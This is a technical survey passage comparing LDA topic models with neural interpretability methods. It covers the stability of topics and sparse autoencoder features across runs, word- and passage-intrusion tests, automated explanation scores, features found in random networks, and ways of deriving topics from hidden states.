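| LLooM | 0.16 | 44 | 0.11 | 269 |
| BASS | 0.45 | 46 on average | 0.18 | 53 on average |

The language-model tools produced topics that were easier to read than LDA's, and judges who compared people's answers preferred, on average, those written with the tools. But LDA's groups matched the true categories better than those of either fully automatic tool. TopicGPT reduced the 16 science fiction themes to four generic topics. On specialized texts such as the bills, the language models' topics were often too general to teach people much about the documents. BASS did best on the bills, after each person had labeled only about 50 documents.

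Language models have improved a great deal since this study, so newer ones would probably generate better topics. But a fluent description, such as one that defines "Land Management" as policies on how people use and conserve land, still has to match the documents assigned to it. Readers may even miss a mismatch more easily than they would with LDA's keywords, because a list of words looks as if it needs interpreting.

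## Would a second run find the same topics?

A label can fit a topic's documents and still depend on chance, because most fitting algorithms start from random numbers. This is why Murdock's repeated fits of *The Origin of Species* had different leading topics. If a topic appears in one run but not the next, it depends partly on the run, and so does any finding that relies on it.

*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) takes its standard from content analysis. A person who sorts the same texts twice, with a long gap in between, should sort them the same way both times. The paper applies this standard to topic models because most users want the models for content analysis. In a random sample of 50 studies from outside computer science, 94 percent used a topic model to find categories for people to read.

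### Several answers for the same documents

Runs can disagree because different topics, like the 80/20 blends in an earlier section, can fit the same documents equally well. In the doctor and tax example, blend each topic with a tenth of the other, and describe the same document as 75 percent blended topic 1 and 25 percent blended topic 2:

| Word | Blended topic 1 | Blended topic 2 | Document (0.75 × topic 1 + 0.25 × topic 2) |
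|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.455 | 0.095 | 0.365 |
| patient | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.295 |
| tax | 0.095 | 0.455 | 0.185 |
| budget | 0.085 | 0.365 | 0.155 |

The last column matches the one the original topics gave with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so we can't tell from the document's words which description is right. In general, a medical share of a becomes (a − 0.1)/0.8. This formula works for any document that is between 10 and 90 percent medical. A document that is 95 percent medical would need a share of 106 percent, so the blend is impossible for a collection with such documents.

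The two topics can also move further apart. We can subtract a little of topic 2 from topic 1, and a little of topic 1 from topic 2, until "tax" has probability zero in topic 1 and "doctor" has probability zero in topic 2. In the order of the table, the probabilities are then about 0.55, 0.44, 0 and 0.01 for topic 1 and 0, 0.01, 0.55 and 0.44 for topic 2. With these topics, the same document is 66 percent medical. Every mixture of the original topics is also a mixture of the sharper ones, so no document can rule out the sharper pair.

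A reader would give the medical topic the same label in all three versions, since "doctor" and "patient" are always at the top of the list, but the measured share is 66, 70 or 75 percent depending on the version. This kind of ambiguity harms researchers who use topics as measurements more than those who only read them.

### When only one answer fits

Adams (2016), in *Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, works out when a two-topic model has a single solution. Each topic needs a word that never occurs in the other, and the collection needs at least one document without topic 1 and one without topic 2. The original example doesn't meet the first condition because every word has a probability of at least 0.05 in both topics.

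Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, get a single answer by assuming more about the words and less about the documents. They require every topic to have an anchor word, which has a probability of at least p in that topic and zero in all the others. "Soccer" might be the anchor for a topic about sports. In the four-word example, only the sharpest pair meets this condition, with "doctor" and "tax" as anchors. This rules out the other versions even if every document is mixed.

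When topics have anchor words, their algorithm provably recovers the topics to any chosen accuracy, given enough documents. The number of documents needed can grow with 1/p⁶, where p is how common the anchor words are, so anchors half as common may require 64 times as many documents. The guarantee does not cover each document's topic proportions, because a short document is too small a sample to reveal them exactly.

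Arora and colleagues consider the condition mild because a model usually has thousands of words and only 50 to 100 topics. If the condition held strictly, though, an article on foreign policy that mentions soccer once would have to be partly about sports.

LDA also narrows the choice by assuming that topic proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, which lets them come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If the original shares in the example do so, the blended topics would need negative shares for some documents, and the sharper topics would have shares that all lie between 9 and 91 percent, which no Dirichlet distribution produces. *Moment-Based Inference for Regression with Latent Dirichlet Covariates* (2026) proves that under LDA's assumptions, the probabilities of three-word combinations determine the topics, apart from their order.

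That result needs exact probabilities and texts generated as LDA assumes. *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses* (2019) points out that with a real collection, the Dirichlet assumption only pulls the estimates towards certain values without determining them.

An algorithm may miss the best answer even when there is only one. Finding the topics that make the documents most probable is NP-hard even for two topics, according to *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012), so no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical algorithms improve a starting guess step by step and can stop at a local mode, a solution that no small change improves, although a very different one may fit better. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) examines this problem using topic models as its case.

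### How to compare two runs

Topics have no fixed order, so topic 7 in one run may correspond to topic 31 in another. Hoyle and colleagues measure the distance between every topic in the first run and every topic in the second. They then find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance and report the average distance per pair. Every topic is matched, even if nothing in the other run resembles it.

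The distance between two topics is one minus the rank-biased overlap of their ranked word lists. This overlap is a weighted average, over each depth d, of the share of the first d words that the lists have in common, with more weight on small values of d. The lists "doctor, patient, nurse" and "doctor, patient, hospital" share 1/1, 2/2 and 2/3 of their words at depths 1, 2 and 3, which gives an overlap of 0.73 with a usual choice of weights. If the second list were "patient, doctor, hospital", the overlap would fall to 0.63. A simpler measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words and gives 2/4 in both cases.

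### How much topics change between runs

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA, in the Mallet implementation, with four neural topic models. Two of these, Dirichlet-VAE and the contextualized topic model, appear in earlier sections. The third, Scholar, can also use information about each document, such as its author, and the fourth is a version of Scholar that also learns from a pretrained language model. The researchers fitted each model ten times with different, randomly chosen settings, because users rarely know which settings are best. The table gives the average distances for 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words. A distance of 0 means the lists are identical.

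| Model | Wikipedia, words | Wikipedia, documents | US bills, words | US bills, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (Mallet) | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Contextualized topic model | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Scholar | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Scholar with a language model | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Dirichlet-VAE | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

LDA's word lists changed least between runs in all 16 combinations of collection, vocabulary size and number of topics. Even for LDA, a topic's top documents changed far more than its words did. Some of this change is harmless, since many documents may have nearly equal shares of a topic. But a researcher who names topics by reading their top documents, as Ying and colleagues recommend, would read partly different documents after a second run.

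Much of the neural models' instability came from changes in their settings. When good settings were fixed and only the random start varied, these models became steadier, although LDA was still the steadiest in most cases.

Topics from two runs can also be a large distance apart and still cover the same subject. In one LDA topic about storms, "storm", "tropical" and "hurricane" appeared near the top in every run that Hoyle and colleagues printed. The matching Dirichlet-VAE topic began "tropical mph storm hurricane" in one run and "cyclone extratropical dvorak southwestward" in another. Both lists are about the weather, but the second would baffle many readers. None of 35 recent papers introducing neural topic models compared the stability of their topics.

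LDA looks less stable in studies that compare how runs group the documents. Over 100 runs with seven topics on a news collection, *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) found an average agreement of 0.66 for LDA and 0.78 for non-negative matrix factorization, where 1 means identical groupings. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) fitted three methods to 12,747 posts about QAnon, with 50 topics and three runs each. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method based on a language model, and 0.14 for LDA.

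BERTopic has an advantage because its pretrained document vectors are the same in every run, so only the steps that compress and group them can vary. Its results can still differ between runs, and *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports an index of about 0.72 for standard embedding clustering. LDA's results also depend on the software, and Hoyle and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that the approximations in some other packages produce worse topics than Mallet's sampling. The QAnon result is therefore weak evidence for a general ranking, though it is a good reason to test LDA's stability on each new collection.

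### Repeatable topics can still be wrong

A model could give the same wrong topics every time. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, tested this with artificial documents whose true topics they knew. They generated 50 collections from the same ten topics, using the process by which LDA assumes documents are produced, and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones.

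Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, lets other researchers reproduce a result exactly, but it doesn't make the topics any less arbitrary. A more informative check is to change the seed and see which topics reappear.

### Averaging over runs

Hoyle and colleagues also tried to use the variation between runs. They pooled the topics from ten runs, grouped similar ones and averaged the word probabilities and document shares within each group. Across 400 comparisons, the combined model matched human categories better than the median single run in 97 percent of cases and always beat the worst run. This shows that the combined topics are more useful, but not whether a second set of ten runs would produce the same ones.

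The method requires fitting the model ten times instead of once, and someone has to choose how to group the topics. In LDA, a document's topic shares sum to one, but the averaged shares may not if a group contains two topics from one run and none from another. A topic that appeared in only two of the ten runs may be lost in a neighboring group, even if the researcher needed it.

### Do sparse autoencoder features recur?

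Sparse autoencoders also start from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of them on the same language model activations, changing only the seed. They paired features one to one, much as Hoyle and colleagues paired topics, but by the cosine similarity of their directions. They did this once with the directions that detect features and once with those that rebuild the hidden state, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

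Separate runs shared 42 percent of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs with different seeds for the small model, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger sets of features. LDA runs also agreed less as the number of topics grew. On Wikipedia, the distance between their word lists rose from 0.26 with 25 topics to 0.39 with 200.

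How many features recur across runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Many recent autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps only the k strongest features for each word. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three of these per setting on a very small language model. The share of features that recurred in all three runs was 64 percent with k at 64, 56 percent with k at 128, and 3 percent with k at 256.

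Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the hidden states of the language model GPT-2. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. An older design, which penalizes the total strength of the active features, had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the hidden states less accurately.

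The unstable features resembled the blended topics. Individual features rarely reappeared, but together they covered roughly the same region of the hidden state in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which they placed in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, just as many pairs of topics can describe the same documents.

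### Are the stable features the readable ones?

Both studies found that stable features are easier to explain on average. They used an automatic test in which a language model explains a feature and the score measures how well the explanation picks out the texts that activate the feature. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had perfect scores. Explanations of stable features mentioned phrases more often, and fragments of words less often, than explanations of unstable features.

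The link is loose, however. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, but the feature had no counterpart in the second run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights can also get high scores, although few of them recur. A feature that is easy to explain may therefore reveal little about what the network has learned.

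*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used an intruder test on features from a model that predicts protein structures. A language model had to spot the one protein segment out of five that did not belong with a feature. Nine of the 17 stable features passed, compared with 8 of the 124 others. But the language model mostly looked for a repeated amino acid, and selecting features by that property found more of the passing ones than selecting them by stability. Keeping only stable features would also have discarded four that track zinc-binding sites, which the researchers had confirmed against a protein database.

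Checking stability takes a lot of compute because it requires training several autoencoders. Lim and colleagues instead estimated it from six statistics of a single run, which ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 percent of the time. To get a more stable set of features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several runs, kept the features that recurred most and briefly retrained the resulting autoencoder. Its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary autoencoder, but the method requires extra training runs.

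### Comparing topics with features

The figures for topics and features are on different scales. The distance of 0.32 is an average over all pairs of word lists, whether they match well or badly, while the 30 percent figure includes only pairs above a cutoff. Hoyle and colleagues changed the models' settings between runs, whereas the autoencoder studies changed only the starting weights and kept the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. An autoencoder with 131,000 features also has far more chances to split a subject differently from one run to the next than a topic model with 50 topics does.

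Two runs of an autoencoder also start from the same trained network, while two runs of LDA start again from the documents. A closer equivalent to rerunning LDA would be to retrain the language model as well, and the networks that Brown and colleagues retrained ended up with different hidden units. But anyone who studies one published network sees the same hidden units every time, even if those units are hard to read.

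A direct comparison would fit LDA and a sparse autoencoder to the same documents, changing only the seed between runs, and describe the features by word lists, as Girrbach and Akata did. The same matching rule could then score both models.

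## How do neural hidden units do on the same human tests?

Word intrusion can test anything that ranks words, including the dimensions of a word embedding. An embedding represents each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, and each position in the vector is a dimension. Researchers can sort the vocabulary by its values on one dimension, take the top words as they would for a topic, and add an intruder. Several groups did this between 2012 and 2019.

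### Dense, sparse and topic-derived word vectors

Most embeddings are dense, meaning nearly all of a word's numbers are nonzero. The groups suspected that people would find sparse vectors, which are mostly zeros, easier to read. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) explains why with the example of Pittsburgh. People describe the city by its large bridges and erratic weather, not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

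Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell tested this in 2012 on vectors computed from word co-occurrence counts. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the intruder for 46 percent of 300 dense dimensions, and for 92 percent of dimensions from a method that allows few nonzero values and no negative ones.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted four sets of dense word embeddings into longer, sparse vectors. Three judges tried to pick the intruder from sets of five words, such as "identity" in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". Their average accuracy was 57 percent on the dense vectors and 71 percent on the sparse ones, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

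Subramanian and colleagues started with 300-number word vectors from GloVe, which fits vectors to co-occurrence counts, and word2vec, a shallow neural network that learns from neighboring words. They used a small autoencoder to turn each vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, few of them active for any one word. "Mathematics" had one of its most extreme values on a word2vec dimension whose top words were "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker". One of the new dimensions grouped it with "theorem, mathematical, mathematician, equations".

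*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) builds word embeddings with LDA. For each word in the vocabulary, the method pools all the words that occur near it into one document. It then fits LDA with 3,000 topics to these documents. Merging near-duplicates leaves 2,250 topics, and each word's vector gives its share in each topic. "Cell", for example, has shares in topics about biology, prisons, batteries and mobile phones.

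| Test | Dense dimensions | Sparse dimensions | Dimensions from LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 46% | 92% | – |
| 2015 | 57% | 71% | – |
| 2017, GloVe | 23% | 28% (2015 method), 68% (SPINE) | – |
| 2017, word2vec | 26% | 42% (2015 method), 75% (SPINE) | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 75% |

LDA's dimensions were far easier to interpret than word2vec's, but no easier than those an autoencoder extracted from word2vec. The LDA and autoencoder dimensions both have few active values per word and no negative ones. The results suggest that these two properties make a dimension interpretable, whether it comes from a statistical model or a neural network.

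The comparison between LDA and SPINE is loose, because Panigrahi and colleagues tested only their own dimensions and copied the other scores from the SPINE paper. Scores can vary widely between tests. The 2015 method scored 71 percent when its inventors, Faruqui and colleagues, tested it, but 28 or 42 percent when Subramanian and colleagues did. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the greatest variance in each embedding, whereas Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random and also cut the method's GloVe vectors from 3,000 numbers to 1,000 to match their own. Subramanian and colleagues had also tuned SPINE on the coherence score of Lau and colleagues, while the older method's settings came from a word similarity task.

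The low scores of dense embeddings are also weak evidence about deep networks. Panigrahi and colleagues note that many embeddings can be rotated without becoming less useful, so there is little reason to expect a single dimension to match an idea, as with the units of the rotated linear layer. Hidden units that pass through ReLU might do better. Subramanian and colleagues note that dense vectors capture meaning, since similar words lie close together.

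When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 or more dimensions, the dimensions became more readable according to both human ratings and coherence scores, but the vectors did much worse on other language tasks. In the extreme case, each word would have its own dimension, so the vectors would be easy to read but would contain no information about how words relate.

### Passages instead of word lists

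Current language models compute a new hidden state each time a word appears, so a unit may be active on "apple" in one sentence and inactive on it in another, which a word list would not show. Word lists can also be ambiguous. In Klindt and colleagues' example, "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used short passages instead of words. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and tested 56 of the features. Each puzzle had five passages of 32 tokens (words or word pieces). Four passages activated the feature, and the tokens where it activated were highlighted. The fifth activated other features but not this one, and had random tokens highlighted.

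The two researchers solved the puzzles themselves, usually 10 to 20 per feature. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. These shares are approximate, because a feature's score on 15 puzzles has a standard error of about 12 percentage points if its true rate is 65 percent. On a separate set of 40 features, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, although each feature had only three to five puzzles.

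Paulo and Belrose also sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten ranges, called deciles, and took all four real passages in a puzzle from the same decile. Accuracy was 78 percent in the strongest decile and fell as activation weakened, though it stayed above chance.

A further test suggests that many features respond to different things when they activate weakly than when they activate strongly. The language model Llama 3.1 70B saw five passages that all activated a feature and had to pick out the one from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature simply marked the presence of one idea, weak and strong passages would look alike, and the model would have to guess, with a 20 percent chance of being right. It was right 51 percent of the time when four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. When four came from the weakest and the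 intruder from the strongest, it did worse than chance, at around 13 percent. A person who names a feature after its strongest passages may therefore be describing only some of its uses, as Schmidt nearly did with the whaling topic.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The 2009 topics got a score of about 0.8, but with six words per puzzle instead of five passages. A simple correction puts the results on one scale, on which 0 means guessing and 1 means never missing an intruder:

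corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

For LDA this gives (0.80 − 0.17) / 0.83, or about 0.76. For the sparse autoencoder features it gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.56.

| What people judged | Accuracy | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA topics, 2009 study | about 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, strongest decile | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Word2Sense dimensions | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
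| SPINE dimensions from word2vec | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, all deciles | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Dense word2vec dimensions | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

LDA topics lead the features by 0.20, partly because the two tests sample differently. The 2009 puzzles used only each topic's five most probable words, while the feature puzzles drew on both weak and strong activations. In the strongest decile of activations, which is the closest match to a topic's top words, the gap shrinks to 0.03. A fairer test of topics would include words from further down the list, since the top ten often hold only a small part of a topic's probability.

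The correction assumes that people who can't see the answer pick at random, but the "taxis" puzzle showed that they don't always do so. The studies also combined their judges' answers in different ways. Suppose each of three people finds the intruder 60 percent of the time and spreads their wrong answers evenly among the other options. Averaging the individual answers gives 60 percent. Subramanian and colleagues took the majority answer and picked one at random when all three disagreed, which would give 72 percent. Panigrahi and colleagues counted three-way splits as failures, which would give 65 percent.

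Other differences are harder to adjust for. The people who judged the features had built the test, while those who judged the topics were strangers paid a few cents per set of puzzles. A highlighted passage also helps a judge far more than five bare words. The features came from a very small language model, and no one knows how they would compare with the features of a model thousands of times larger. People could judge every topic in models with 50 to 150 topics, but 56 features are a tiny sample of what an autoencoder learns. These differences make a gap of 0.03 or even 0.20 too small to interpret, but they probably don't explain all of the 0.68 gap between topics and dense word2vec dimensions.

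### Single neurons and larger models

The intruder passages tested features that a separate network learned after SmolLM2 had finished training. Paulo and Belrose did not run the same test on the raw neurons, so their 65 percent result is little evidence about the hidden units in the original claim. They expected neurons to do poorly because many are polysemantic.

In a common test of raw units in image networks, a person sees two images and says which one strongly activates a given unit, so guessing is right half the time. Klindt and colleagues describe earlier work in which they automated such judgments and found that well-chosen combinations of units were, on average, easier to interpret than single units. In *Network Dissection*, random combinations were less interpretable than single units. These findings are consistent because some combinations are easier to interpret than single units,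 but a random combination is unlikely to be one of them.

Size alone does not seem to make image networks easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reached this conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the readability of features from larger language models without human judges. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights to find how much the feature raises each token's score. Ranking the tokens by this increase gives each feature a word list much like a topic's. One list began "freezer, refrigeration, ice, chilled".

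A feature passed if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24 percent of features passed in the smaller Gemma and 26 percent in the larger. In Llama, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. A language model that judged the lists of top tokens without knowing which features had passed usually agreed with the test results (kappa of 0.83).

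These shares aren't comparable to LDA's 0.8. Liu and Deng chose each cutoff so that half of the features in one layer would meet it, and the shares depend on that choice. The spelling rule would also reject good topics like "city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor", where everyone found the intruder, because their words are not variants of one another. A feature that fails may still do something a word list can't show, such as changing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

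Liu and Deng also checked whether the lists described what the features do. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in the score of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that passed, depending on the layer and model, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparable features that failed. LDA's topics don't need this check because they are components of the model itself.

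### Language models that explain features

Human tests are too expensive for whole autoencoders. At the $7 per topic that Hoyle and colleagues paid, judging 32,768 features would cost about $229,000. Researchers therefore score explanations that a language model writes from activating passages, as in the stability studies. The score measures how well a language model can use the explanation to predict the feature's behavior, commonly in one of three ways:

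- **Simulation.** The model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- **Detection.** The model picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees passages with highlighted tokens and says whether the highlights are where the feature is active.

Paulo and Belrose object that a low score may come from a bad explanation of a clear feature. People can also recognize a pattern without being able to describe it in a sentence. To see how much this matters, they compared several automatic scores with human accuracy on the intruder puzzles for the same 56 features.

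| Automatic score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving the intruder puzzles | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of passages, from a small embedding model | 0.48 |

Giving a language model the same puzzles matched people's results most closely, though the model's results usually made features look less readable than people's did. The choice of model matters, since the small Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

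Liu and Deng emphasize a second weakness of explanation scores. An explanation drawn from activating passages describes when a feature is active but not what it does to the model's output. In another 2025 paper, Paulo and Belrose replaced a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its explanation and checked whether the language model still worked. The results were mostly negative, so even explanations that score well can leave out much of what the model needs.

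Good scores can also hide exceptions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short" and "small", because features specific to those words have taken over its role. They show that training encourages this. Suppose that rebuilding the hidden state for "small" takes a strength of 3 on the "starts with S" feature and 4 on a feature for the word itself, and the two directions are at right angles. If the autoencoder is penalized by total strength, the penalty is 7. If the word's own feature shifts to cover both directions, it needs a strength of only √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the general feature can switch off. Under a TopK rule, the change frees one of the k slots.

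A person who sees "seven", "sun" and "Sarah" highlighted would label this feature "starts with S" and solve most intruder puzzles about it, but the label would wrongly imply that the feature also responds to "small". Anyone can look up a missing word's probability in a topic's table, but to find a feature's exceptions, someone has to think of them and test them on text.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

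If a feature is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, a network with random weights should have nothing to reveal. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, a family of language models that range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

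- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, except that it kept the trained word embeddings;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that no word looked the same twice.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of the features and judged them, mostly by fuzzing. The score was the chance that the judge would rate a correctly highlighted example above a wrongly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5.

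Heap and colleagues suggest a reason that needs no learning. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where each column of D is a direction and z is a list of strengths, nearly all zero. In text, z might record which word is present. A layer with random weights W turns the state into

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same, so an autoencoder can still recover z. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments the random networks preserved this structure or made it stronger.

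The features support this account. In the random models, a typical feature was active on only one token or a few, so it was easy to explain, and a judge could quickly tell whether the right token was highlighted. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on more distinct tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract ideas. The explanation score did not reflect this difference, but a simple measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads across tokens did.

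Other experiments have distinguished trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers well, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. In a 2024 study of chess-playing models, Karvonen and colleagues extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, because a useful idea such as a knight fork need not be rare on the board, whereas a word like "serendipitous" is rare and already carries its own meaning. They argue only that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, and they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

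A language model gave these scores, so human judges might have noticed that the random networks' features only detected particular words. But Paulo and Belrose's intruder puzzles would probably not have exposed this, because four passages with the same word highlighted are among the easiest puzzles for a person to solve.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to learn. LDA has no trained network between the reader and the text, and its topics are meant to describe word patterns in the documents. A feature that is readable because it follows a word or a subject can still help someone sort documents, even if the network contributed nothing. But someone who reads features to find out what a language model has learned needs evidence that the same features don't appear when the weights are random.

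## Can a network's hidden states be turned into topics?

Several methods build topics from a neural network's internal values. They take single units, cluster embeddings, or split hidden states into features, then attach words to each unit, cluster, or feature. How readable the topics look depends heavily on the rule for choosing those words, which suggests that topics seem more interpretable than hidden states partly because of how people read the states.

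### Neural topic models: one unit per topic

In most neural topic models, each topic is a hidden unit, one of the K numbers that the encoder passes to the decoder. To find a topic's words, a researcher sets its unit to 1 and the others to 0, runs the decoder, and lists the highest-scoring words. These units are easy to turn into topics because there are few of them, they are next to the output, and their only purpose is to summarize documents.

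Even in neural topic models, a single unit may be the wrong thing to interpret, according to *Towards Reinterpreting Neural Topic Models via Composite Activations* (Lim and Lauw, 2022). In one model with 50 topics, a document's strongest unit had an average activation of only 0.16, so activation was spread across several units. Lim and Lauw looked for sets of up to five units that were often active together and averaged their word scores. They kept the combinations with the most coherent word lists, while limiting how many words the lists shared.

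One unit's list began "truth, absolute, gay, relationship, moral" and another's "science, existence, objective, scientist, atheism", with coherence scores of 0.06 and 0.05. The combined list, "absolute, truth, atheism, belief, atheist", scored 0.12. In most experiments, the combined topics were more coherent than the originals and overlapped less. Some improvement was likely because Lim and Lauw chose the combinations for their coherence, though they ran the final test on a different collection. Combining the units changed how the network's weights were read without changing the weights themselves.

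### Embedding clustering: groups first, words later

Sia, Dalmia and Mielke (2020), in *Tired of Topic Models?*, clustered the vocabulary instead of the documents. They grouped pretrained word vectors into 20 clusters and described each cluster by the words nearest its center. For a cluster about computer hardware, the list began "vram, vesa, cmos, portable, micron". The theme makes sense, but the words are rare, and the list's coherence score (NPMI) was −0.36.

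They then took the 100 words nearest the center and ranked them by how often they occur in the collection. The list now began "drive, hard, card, computer, chip" and scored 0.15. On newsgroup posts, reranking raised the average score across six kinds of embedding from −0.21 to 0.20, without moving any word to another cluster. The best combination of embedding and clustering method matched LDA's 0.26.

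Clustering the vocabulary puts "apple" in one group, whether it means the fruit or the company. In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (2020), Thompson and Mimno instead clustered individual occurrences of words, using the vectors that language models such as BERT compute for each word in context. The resulting clusters resembled LDA topics and were at least as good, even with many topics for a small collection. This makes sense because LDA also sorts word occurrences into groups, using the other words in the document and the topics assigned to the same word elsewhere.

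Document embeddings can also be turned into topics. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Neural Topic Modelling Better than Clustering?* that clustering sentence embeddings gave more coherent and more varied topics than neural topic models, provided the method for selecting words was suitable.

BERTopic relies on word counts for this step. Top2Vec describes a cluster by the words nearest its center, but Grootendorst objected that a cluster can have an irregular shape, so its center may not be typical of its documents. BERTopic therefore joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text and scores each word t in cluster c by

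W(t, c) = tf(t, c) · log(1 + A / tf(t)),

where tf(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, tf(t) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster.

Suppose clusters average 10,000 words. "Patient" occurs 200 times in a medical cluster and 250 times overall, so it scores 200 × log 41, or about 743. "Time" occurs 300 times in the cluster but 6,000 times overall, so it scores 300 × log 2.67, or about 294. "Patient" ranks higher even though it is less frequent in the cluster.

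BERTopic uses the embeddings to group documents, but not to choose the words for each topic. Grootendorst tried four embedding models on newsgroup posts, and BERTopic's coherence stayed between 0.149 and 0.173. Switching Top2Vec to one of the same models lowered its coherence from 0.192 to 0.068, probably because that model, unlike Top2Vec's usual embeddings, does not place words and documents in a shared space.

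BERTopic can also recompute the word scores for each period, so a cluster's word list can change while the cluster stays the same. A cluster about cars might feature "Tesla" in 2020 but not in 1990. The list describes the documents in the cluster and doesn't show what any coordinate of the embedding means.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

A sparse autoencoder looks inside the vector. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual training objective. In slightly simplified notation, for a hidden state or embedding x, it is

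‖x − Wa‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and a is the list of feature strengths, which are never negative. The first term is the squared error between x and its reconstruction Wa. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths and multiplies the sum by a constant λ. A larger λ pushes more strengths to exactly zero. Many recent autoencoders use the TopK rule instead of this penalty.

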